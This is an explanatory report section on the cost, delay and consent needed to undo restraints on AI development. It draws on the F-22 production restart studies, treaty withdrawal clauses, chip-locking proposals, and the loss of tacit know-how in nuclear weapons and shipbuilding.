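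### When it pays to keep capacity warm

A company can keep K low by paying to stay ready. Let h be the holding cost per month, T the length of the restraint in months, and S the money saved on restarting. For a company that is sure to resume, staying ready saves money overall if h × T is less than S.

Suppose Alder spends $10 million a month to keep its team and cluster ready. A restart would then cost $20 million, compared with $200 million if it had let everything go. The saving, S, is $180 million, so Alder breaks even at 18 months. If it has only a one-half chance of ever resuming, the expected saving is $90 million and it breaks even at nine months.

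Staying ready may also make the restart quicker. If it brings Alder back six months sooner and each of those months earns $20 million in profit, the benefit of staying ready when a restart is certain rises from $180 million to $300 million. The break-even point moves from 18 months to 30.

Often nobody knows how long a restraint will last. One cautious rule is to stay ready until the holding cost reaches S, and then let the capacity go. If the restraint ends after 12 months, Alder has spent $120 million, which is the least it could have spent. If it lasts five years, Alder spends $180 million on holding and then another $180 million on the more expensive restart, twice what it would have spent by letting everything go on the first day. The rule never costs more than twice what Alder would have spent had it known the length in advance. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem,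 after a skier who must choose between renting and buying without knowing how many days they will ski.

Alder can decide separately what to do with each asset. A saved model costs very little to store but could be very expensive to retrain, so Alder should keep it almost regardless of how long the restraint might last. Idle chips are expensive to keep and other companies will pay to use them, so Alder might rent them out within weeks.

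### The F-22 production line

The American F-22 fighter shows how these costs compare in practice. In April 2009 the Department of Defense decided to end production, for which Congress had authorised 187 aircraft. *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), a study the Air Force had requested from the research organisation RAND before the decision, uses data collected up to March 2008. It compares the cost of another 75 aircraft if the line continued at 20 a year, if it slowed to five a year for three years before speeding up again, and if it stopped for two years and restarted.

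| Option | Closing, storage and restart work | Average cost per aircraft | Total for 75 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $79 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |
| Slow down, then speed up | $111 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Stop for two years, then restart | $513 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |

These figures are in 2008 dollars, and each includes $79 million for closing the line at the end. A two-year stop would raise the total by $4.0 billion, or 31%. RAND puts the increase at 40%, which matches its totals after it adds expected inflation. Including inflation makes the increase look larger because more of the restart's spending comes later.

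Only $434 million of the extra $4.0 billion pays for storing and restarting the line. Most of the rest arises because each aircraft would cost more to build, as workers would have to relearn part of the job and the restarted line would make only five aircraft in its first year and ten in its second. An estimate that covered only storage and restart would miss about nine-tenths of the increase. An AI developer could also underestimate the cost of restarting if it counted hiring and repairs but not the compute wasted by a team out of practice.

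The $434 million is made up of $104 million for the stoppage and $330 million for the restart. The stoppage figure covers work such as packing and storing tools. The largest item in the restart figure is $129 million for requalifying suppliers, which means checking again that they can make parts to the required standard. The restart figure also includes $65 million to keep 100 key workers on the programme during the two years. That is a holding cost, so the restart itself comes to $265 million. These are rough estimates, and RAND's range for the $330 million figure is $150 million to $554 million.

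Slowing the line down would cost $1 billion less than stopping and restarting it if the Air Force bought all 75 aircraft. Slowing was much less attractive if the Air Force was not certain to want them all, because, by RAND's estimate, the first 15 would each cost more than twice what the Air Force was then paying.

Keeping the tools was much better value. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) puts the extra cost of storing every production tool, rather than only those needed for repairs, at $17 million up front and $150,000 a year after that. Those extra tools had originally cost $194 million. Assuming the Air Force would otherwise have had to replace them at that price, storing them for ten years was worthwhile if the chance of a restart was at least about one in ten. The Air Force stored the main production tools at an army depot in California.

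The same study puts the one-time cost of a restart at $307 million after a gap of at least two and a half years. The Air Force's next study, which Congress ordered in 2016 and received in June 2017, put start-up costs at $9.9 billion over five years, about 32 times as much. That figure comes from The War Zone's *Here’s The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018), which is based on a copy of the study released under freedom of information law.

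| Start-up item | Cost in 2016 dollars |
|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5,768 million |
| Additional government costs | $1,498 million |
| Requalifying sources of parts and materials | $1,218 million |
| Other restart costs | $1,156 million |
| Refurbishing the tools | $228 million |

The Air Force still had about 95% of the F-22's tools, but tooling accounts for little more than 2% of the estimated cost of restarting production. More than half is for redesigning subsystems. The radar and engine were no longer in production, the software would also need replacing, and the estimate included an allowance for anything else that needed redesign. The Air Force had preserved what was cheap to preserve, while the industry moved on to other products. An AI developer could face a similar problem after a long pause. Its saved model would be intact, but the chips and software the model was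 built for might no longer be on sale.

Delay does not account for the whole increase, because the Air Force included government costs and the cost of a redesign, which RAND had left out. RAND had assumed that a restarted line would build the existing design. Without those costs, the Air Force's figure is $2.6 billion, still more than eight times the earlier $307 million. Inflation explains little of the remaining difference. The Air Force was also considering 194 aircraft instead of 75, which may have raised its estimate.

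A longer stop seems to have added mainly to one-time costs, and the price of each aircraft did not rise in the same way. The Air Force expected to pay $216 million for the first aircraft and $206 million for the last, while RAND had estimated an average of $233 million for the smaller order. This is consistent with older research that RAND cites on 11 aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes, which found no correlation between the length of a gap and later unit costs.

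The $9.9 billion estimate may be too high. The War Zone calls the start-up costs "peculiarly high" and suggests that the Air Force may have settled on its conclusion before the study began. The Air Force worried that new F-22s would compete for money with the newer F-35 fighter, and it did not consider whether F-35 parts or suppliers could reduce the cost. The study cost only about $37,000 and relied heavily on RAND's 2011 work. The study is better evidence about which items become expensive than about the exact total.

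The Air Force left the F-22 production line closed. Its secretary, Heather Wilson, estimated that getting the line ready would cost $7 billion to $10 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. In a statement quoted in The War Zone's *Study On Restarting F-22 Production Has Finally Arrived, Here's The Verdict*, Wilson said the money would go into existing plans for fighters and "not into restarting a line from an older aircraft".

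This is roughly what Dixit's model predicts. The whole restarted programme would have cost about $50 billion, or $259 million per aircraft. Continuing in 2010 would have cost $173 million per aircraft, or somewhat under $200 million after inflation. If the Air Force valued another F-22 at $225 million throughout, it should have kept the line open in 2010 and left it closed in 2017. The F-35 had also become available in the meantime, which made another F-22 less valuable and further weakened the case for restarting.

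### Money buys speed only up to a point

A developer can often shorten a restoration by spending more, but each additional month saved tends to cost more than the one before. Suppose Alder can pay its tenant to return the chips up to two months early, at $4 million for each month saved, and can speed up hiring by up to two months, at $6 million for each month saved. It cannot shorten the cluster work or the trial runs.

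| Time to restore | What Alder must speed up | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nothing | $0 |
| 5 months | Chips by one month | $4 million |
| 4 months | Chips by two months and hiring by one | $14 million |
| 3 months | Impossible | No amount is enough |

Saving the first month costs $4 million and saving the second costs $10 million, because by then both chains are equally long and Alder has to shorten both. After that, the remaining chip delay, the cluster work and the trial runs take four months no matter how much Alder spends.

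The F-22 had similar limits. The main contractors told RAND that requalifying a supplier's existing process typically takes up to six months, and qualifying a new process takes six months to a year. Finding and qualifying a new supplier for a complex system can take up to five years. More money might pay for a second test rig or a second candidate supplier, but engineers still have to design the part, make it, test it and correct what fails. More money also does little to shorten some steps in data center construction, such as waiting for a grid connection.

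A restart can take years even when it costs relatively little. In March 2010, a U.S. Air Force briefing on a possible export version of the F-22 estimated that restarting production would cost $0.6 billion, but the first aircraft would have been ready six and a half years after the contract. That schedule included developing the export version and, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Export Briefing Shows What It Would Have Taken*, assumed a two-year pause in production. The restart that RAND priced at $307 million would also have needed at least two years of preparation before production began.

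Spending money during a restraint can sometimes prevent delays that later spending cannot. RAND suggested that the cheapest and simplest way to secure parts from the riskiest suppliers might be to buy them while the production line was shut, though the Air Force would have needed permission from Congress. The line would then not have had to wait for those suppliers to requalify, a delay that even paying them double at the restart might not have avoided.

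Time and cost are therefore separate measures, and a useful answer gives both. For Alder, that answer is "six months at no extra cost, or four months for $14 million." Giving only one figure could mislead a company that can restore in four months only if it has the $14 million, or one that has the money but needs to be back in three months.

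## Who else must agree before a measure can be undone?

Other parties can delay or block a restoration even when the developer has the money and the staff. The six-month figure for Alder's restart holds only if its tenant returns the chips and nobody forbids Alder to use them.

| Outside party | How it can hold up restoration | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or treaty partner | Refuses permission, or never answers | Meeting its conditions, bargaining, or leaving the agreement |
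| Chipmaker or grid operator | Serves other buyers first | Paying more, keeping a place in the queue, or finding a substitute |
| Customer or investor | Has committed to somebody else | Better terms, and time |

How easily a regulator's ban ends depends a lot on what happens if the regulator does nothing. A ban with a fixed expiry date ends unless the regulator acts to prolong it, but if a ban lasts until the regulator certifies a safeguard, an overworked agency can keep it in place without refusing anything. Treaty partners may gain from keeping a rival stopped, so they may refuse to lift a restraint or demand something in return.

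Chipmakers and grid operators have a limited amount to sell, so a developer that gave up its place has to queue again for chips or power, even though these suppliers rarely want to keep it out of business. Paying more helps if the supplier can take capacity from another buyer or the developer can go elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer cut off by one cloud provider can move to another in a less regulated country. Further up the supply chain, there may be no alternative supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

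Customers who have switched and investors who have put their money elsewhere usually cannot veto a reversal. If seven in ten customers come back, the company regains roughly 70% of its old sales, whereas a permit is either granted or not. On the three-step scale of third-party dependence, dependence is high when a treaty partner is also a rival, and usually medium when the third parties are suppliers or customers.

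### Five consents at 90% each

Suppose Alder needs five outsiders to agree before it can undo a measure. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Alder therefore has about a 41% chance of being unable to undo the measure, even though each outsider is likely to agree.

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky popularised this kind of calculation in their study of a federal programme in Oakland, California. They calculated that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of clearances rises, even under nearly ideal conditions, according to *Implementation*, Contemporary Thinkers' summary of their book.

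The same calculation applies to delays. If each of the five outsiders has a 90% chance of answering within three months, there is only a 59% chance that Alder will have all five answers by then.

Independence is often a poor assumption, though. Two regulators may read the same accident report, and a change of government may affect every agency at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the political climate is friendly, in which case each outsider agrees 99% of the time. In a hostile climate, each agrees only 54% of the time. Every outsider still has a 90% chance of agreeing overall, but the chance that all five agree rises to 77%, because refusals tend to occur together.

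| Assumption | Chance that Alder gets everything it needs |
|---|---|
| Five independent decisions at 90% | 59% |
| Five decisions affected by a shared political climate | 77% |
| All five always decide alike | 90% |
| No two ever refuse at the same time | 50% |
| One supplier makes three of the five decisions | 73% |
| One sole supplier at 50%, four others at 90% | 33% |
| Any one of three independent suppliers will do, four others at 90% | 66% |

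If each of the five outsiders has a 90% chance of agreeing, the 50% and 90% rows give the lowest and highest possible chances that all five agree, however their decisions are related.

A dominant supplier can raise or lower Alder's chance of getting every consent it needs. If Alder's chips, spare parts and rented computing power all depend on one manufacturer's decision, Alder needs three consents instead of five, and its chance rises to 73%. But if that manufacturer has only a 50% chance of agreeing, Alder's chance cannot exceed 50%, even if everyone else agrees. Needing a part that has three independent suppliers barely lowers Alder's chance, since the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand. The three are much less useful as substitutes if one shortage affects them all.

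If Alder can make a second request to anyone who refuses, and that request is as likely to succeed as the first, its chance rises from 59% to 95% when decisions are independent. With the shared political climate, it rises only from 77% to 86%, because an outsider that refused in a hostile climate will quite likely refuse again. A government could help more by letting one agency decide for all five, which raises the chance to 90% with a single decision.

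Requiring many consents to end a pause can discourage a developer from starting one. In the earlier example of a model that might help attackers, publishing at once was worth 5 units, and waiting was worth 15 units multiplied by the chance of getting permission. If Alder needs five independent consents, waiting is worth about 8.9 units and it should still wait, but if it needs eleven, waiting is worth only 4.7 and it would publish at once.

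### Leaving a treaty

Governments that limit AI by treaty give each other a say in when the limits end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly set out how a state can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START I, for example, allowed a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. A state bound by such a treaty therefore cannot demand release by showing that it has met agreed criteria.

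If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state generally needs the consent of all the other parties to leave, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. International law also makes a narrow exception for an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

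Finke proposes a treaty between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The four months are based on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The members should be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier data center in about four, so Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the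 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had analysed.

Four months would be too long if builders became faster, but members could accept a longer period if they could reliably track or block other states' chips. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because past uses of such clauses have been controversial.

The notice period also covers only the wait until a member is legally free to resume. A member that needs another six months to restart, as Alder did, would begin training ten months after giving notice, while the outsider could begin after four. A four-month notice period therefore protects a member's lead only if the member has kept staff and machines ready, or may hire staff and set up machines during that period.

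*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would be much harder to leave. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would then be legally free of the limits but would lack the hardware to use that freedom. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Instead of leaving, a state could try to persuade the treaty's governing council to relax the limits. The council acts by consensus and starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto any loosening.

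| Agreement | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's proposed AI treaty | 4 months |
| START I | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after the first three years |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 12 months, with surrender or disabling of chips |
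| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, after a minimum term of about 14 |

### Joint keys to the hardware

A government willing to break its word can ignore a notice period. Some researchers therefore propose locks on the chips, with several states holding the keys. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would run a job only if every party had cryptographically signed it. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this arrangement to "distributing a veto".

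Expiring licences are one way to require another party's agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital keys that unlock a set amount of computation. When a chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check for a current authorisation and stop essential operations without one. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of these blocks.

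*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would enforce a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and chips without a current set lock down. A majority of the group can extend the existing rules, so that no single state can force a lockdown by refusing to sign.

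This design makes a restraint easier to prolong than to loosen. Suppose five states hold keys and each has an independent 90% chance of signing any proposal. The chance that all five sign a looser rule is 59%, but the chance that at least three sign an extension of the old rule is 99%.

The group could instead allow a large majority to change the rules. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, any state or bloc with four votes can block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because other members could otherwise write rules aimed at those states' chips. A blocking share would protect each of these states from hostile rules, but the others could use theirs to veto a return to normal.

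Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which the United States and China each install kill switches in the other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. An expired licence can be reversed at no cost once the key-holders agree, but a destroyed chip has to be replaced, so reversal would again depend on the chipmakers as third parties.

These are still proposals, and researchers do not agree on which to pursue. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements. Four included kill switches, and three included expiring licences.

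### Reassuring rivals and keeping a way back

A government risks little by adopting a pause that it can end alone, within a week and at little cost. But its rivals have little reason to trust a pause that could end so soon. Making the pause harder to end would reassure them more, but would also make it riskier to adopt.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise about how to use AI differs from a decision to develop less of it, but both require a government to convince rivals that it won't change course later.

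Sacrifices made today do little to reassure rivals about what a state will do later. A state that planned to exploit its advantage would have at least as much reason to make them, since they might keep its rivals calm until it was ready. The income a country loses during an AI pause also gives it little reason to keep pausing, since staying stopped won't recover that income. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would matter enough to a state about to become dominant. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds.

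Escrow looks more promising to them. A state places something valuable with a third party and loses it if it breaks its commitment. Computer chips suit this well, because a country could house them abroad and use them remotely for permitted work. If the owner broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. During a training pause, escrow would keep the chips earning money and the engineers in practice, so the holding cost could be low. Third-party dependence would be high, since the owner could not resume training on those chips without the host's consent.

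The deposit deters a breach if its value, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds what the state would gain. Suppose a breach would be worth $100 billion to the state and the host has a 50% chance of acting in time. The state must then deposit more than $200 billion worth of chips. If better AI makes the breach worth ten times as much, the deposit must exceed $2 trillion.

Patell and Guest discuss this problem of size and two others. An ordinary deposit must eventually be returned, and then it no longer restrains anyone, although chips that the owner can use remotely could stay abroad indefinitely. A state powerful enough to threaten its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. The United States may not need to go so far, since its rivals are unsure whether it will ever gain a decisive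 advantage or want to use one. Smaller commitments that reassure them somewhat could be enough to prevent a war.

The best argument against binding devices is that they also bind the state that keeps its word. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement that relies on inspection and lets either side leave at once may be more stable than one enforced by locked chips. If one side secretly learns to defeat the locks, it can build a lead while the other frees its own chips, which may take a long time.

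Cheating on an agreement can become worthwhile if the other side can't restart at once. In an invented example, keeping the present balance is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the other side can restart at once, a cheater might win 60% of the races that avoid catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.81, less than keeping the agreement. If the other side must first unlock its chips, the cheater might win 80%, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, more than keeping the agreement.

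Aarne and Petrie accept that binding rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring decisive power, but they did not think this plausible when they wrote. Binding rules would also look better if the locks were very hard to defeat.

Gan reaches a related conclusion using a model of a pause between two countries, in which the threat that the other side will restart helps deter cheating. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier. A follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In the main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, when catch-up time drops below roughly seven months. A country that restarts slowly loses part of the catch-up time before it can respond, so slow restoration would make the agreement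 fail earlier.

Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, makes a similar case from nuclear history in his essay for New Paradigms Forum. After the Cold War the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but stored some of them intact in case relations worsened. Ford argues that without this reserve the United States would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. He also thinks it later let its weapons factories shrink too far. Russia and China know the United States would struggle to build more warheads quickly, and he suspects this has encouraged them to expand their own arsenals.

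Ford's account of the 1990s depends on an untestable judgment about what the United States would have done without the reserve. More seriously, a reserve that reassures its owner can alarm everyone else, as the American bomber conversions alarmed Russia. The United States also still had a large deployed arsenal, so the stored warheads were only a backup. Two AI developers that have stopped at the same level have no comparable protection, and the first to restart might gain a lasting lead.

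Ford himself thinks that Jonathan Schell's plan for disarmed states to stay able to rearm would probably fail, and notes that the strategist Thomas Schelling thought so too. His argument is therefore stronger for a partial restraint, such as a cap on training that lets most work continue, than for a complete halt.

Governments can ease the conflict by making a restart easy to detect instead of slow. A rival's warning time is the time a restart takes minus the time needed to detect it. If a restart takes six months and inspectors detect it after five, rivals get one month's warning. If it takes two months but inspectors detect it on the first day, rivals get two months' warning, even though the restraint is quicker to undo.

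## What know-how is lost while work is stopped?

A developer may have the money, chips and permissions it needs and still find that nobody remembers how to do the work. Some of what skilled people know is explicit, meaning that someone has put it into words, drawings or code that others can store and copy. The rest is tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis quotes this remark in *The Less Apparent Component*, an essay for the CIA's journal on intelligence, and adds that Polanyi used the idea to argue that states could not run science from above.

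### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In a 1995 article (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a long enough halt could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for perhaps two generations, the tacit skill might be lost even though the drawings and the physics would survive. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would in a sense have to invent it again. Supporters of a nuclear test ban had made versions of this argument since the 1950s. Ritchie also counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways a weapons complex breaks down.

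Their first example is the first atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle well, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that designing the weapon would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

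MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet they insisted the programs could not replace judgment. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield was within 25% of it. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers. One of them tried to put the craft into a classified textbook but gave up because the craft was "too dynamic".

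MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology shows that later countries did not build their first atomic bombs much faster than the United States did, which suggests that building one takes more than drawings and physics.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
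| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but the head of the project said his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory. British plans had assumed fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

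But the years in the table depend on more than skill. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however much the designers know, and Britain had less money than the United States. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better comparison because it had access to Los Alamos's documents and to the national stock of bomb material. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that after one of them the tower that had held the device was still standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, so inexperience was not the only cause. The first tests of the other countries in the table all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view.

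Although Iraq's nuclear weapons programme acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs from Western companies before 1991, it still had no settled, practical design when the Gulf War ended it. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the slow progress partly to a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that may have been the programme's intended source of plutonium.

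Mackenzie and Spinardi qualify the claim in several ways. Knowing that a bomb is possible would encourage anyone trying to rebuild one and would tell them where to concentrate. Related skills would survive in nuclear power stations and in firms that work with explosives. A government content with a crude weapon might also avoid much of the difficulty. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their article for *The Independent*, notes that South Africa's programme took short cuts to some extent. Their interviewees also had reasons to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, since many opposed a test ban that threatened their work, but the minority who favoured a ban agreed that it mattered.

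Designers also still have plenty of work when testing stops. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were assessing 150 to 200 reports of scratched or nicked parts a month for each weapon system. Maintaining old weapons keeps some of their judgment in use, though it doesn't teach them whether a new design will explode. The uninvention argument is therefore much stronger when laboratories have closed than when only testing has stopped.

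Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The nuclear record probably supports no stronger claim. Every determined government in the table built a bomb, but none of the later ones did so faster than the first.

### Losing skill without noticing

American nuclear weapons designers have already been through one long pause in testing, a voluntary moratorium that lasted three years from 1958. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in the computer programs grew during those years, especially as some senior people left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effect on ageing weapons of the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and this raised doubts about much of the arsenal.

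People who had seen the programs fail were the most likely to distrust them, so when they left, their skill was lost along with the people most likely to notice it was missing. In 1993, when another long halt seemed likely, one participant in a Los Alamos discussion predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". A developer that asks its remaining staff whether they could still manage a large training run may get a similarly confident answer.

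### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 it decided to make more so that it could refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, no longer knew how to make Fogbank.

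The official explanation comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2009 report *Nuclear Weapons* found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. Fox News quotes the passage in *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

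The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. In September the NNSA made Fogbank one of its main priorities, and the next attempt failed too. The article puts the first success a year later. The NNSA dates successful production from spring 2008, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced. The spring date is more plausible, because the agency completed its first refurbished W76 in September 2008, which the Arms Control Association notes was a year late.

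A newspaper took the delay as a sign that the country was losing its weapons expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the auditors had found mismanagement, including poor handling of a known risk that led to $69 million in cost overruns. Both explanations can be true. Engineers had to work out the process again because staff had retired and records were poor, while an unrealistic timetable and disputes over safety procedures help explain why this delayed the whole programme. If managers had started earlier, the same loss of knowledge might have caused little delay.

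Better records would have helped, but probably not enough. A weapons scientist quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Batches of material vary, suppliers close, and production workers learn to fill gaps in the specifications without telling anyone. Still, engineers did regain the ability to make Fogbank, though slowly.

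### How fast does an organisation forget?

Economists have measured forgetting in factories, where they can count working hours and finished products. They start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory completed more of them, and his estimates led to a rule of thumb that labour per aircraft falls by 20% with each doubling of past output. In this model experience is never lost, so an aircraft built ten years ago counts for as much as one built last month.

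In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple let experience decay. They were studying the American shipyards that mass-produced cargo vessels, the Liberty ships, during the Second World War. Their equation, in the form that Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, uses for aircraft, is

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t − 1) is the previous month's output, and δ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 0.96, a factory with 100 units of experience loses four a month. Building four aircraft a month keeps the stock at 100. If the factory builds only two, the stock shrinks even though production continues.

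When output stops, the share of know-how left after a year is δ¹². The last column of the table uses Wright's 20% rule to show how much labour the first product after the stop would take compared with the last one before it.

| Experience kept each month | Left after 12 months | Labour for the next product |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | 3.0 times as much |
| 85% | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 94% | 48% | 1.3 times |
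| 96% | 61% | 1.2 times |
| 97% | 69% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 100% | The same |

Differences in the monthly retention rate compound over a long closure. A factory that closes for a year keeps only about 3% of its know-how if it retains 75% each month, but about 61% if it retains 96%.

Published estimates cover nearly this whole range. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who says Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the shipyards lost about 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later went back to original records in the National Archives, and his 2007 paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month. The blog post concludes that a closed yard would lose half its knowledge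 in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would still have more than two thirds of its knowledge after a year.

Benkard's figure of 96% comes from Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Labour per aircraft fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. It then rose again, which the ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Lockheed never closed the line, but yearly output varied between four and 42 aircraft as the airline business slumped and recovered.

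A model in which experience decays explained most of the rise. Adding decay took one extra parameter and reduced the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard found that a three-month strike in 1977 could not explain the pattern, and also ruled out the theory that Lockheed had kept surplus workers during the slump, because labour per aircraft peaked when output was high.

The estimates differ partly because the studies handled changes in the product differently. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of the experience gained on the older versions carried over. If an economist treats all versions as the same aircraft, the extra hours spent learning to build the new one look like forgetting. When Benkard allowed for this, the estimated monthly retention rose. Thompson's lower estimate of forgetting at the shipyards also accounts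 for changes in the mix of ships, so some of what the 1990 study measured as forgetting was probably time spent learning to build different ships.

Output per worker is also an imperfect measure of skill. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) found that the gains at Calship, one of the largest yards, came with more machinery per worker and lower quality. Some ships developed fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. Output figures overstate learning when a yard gets faster by cutting corners, and a slowdown to weld more carefully can be mistaken for lost skill.

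Of these figures, 75% is the least plausible as a general rule. Benkard's 96% is based on hours for individual aircraft during a period of sharp ups and downs, which makes forgetting easier to detect, but it describes a single company. A planner with no better information could reasonably assume 94% to 100% and treat anything lower as a sign that most of the staff had left.

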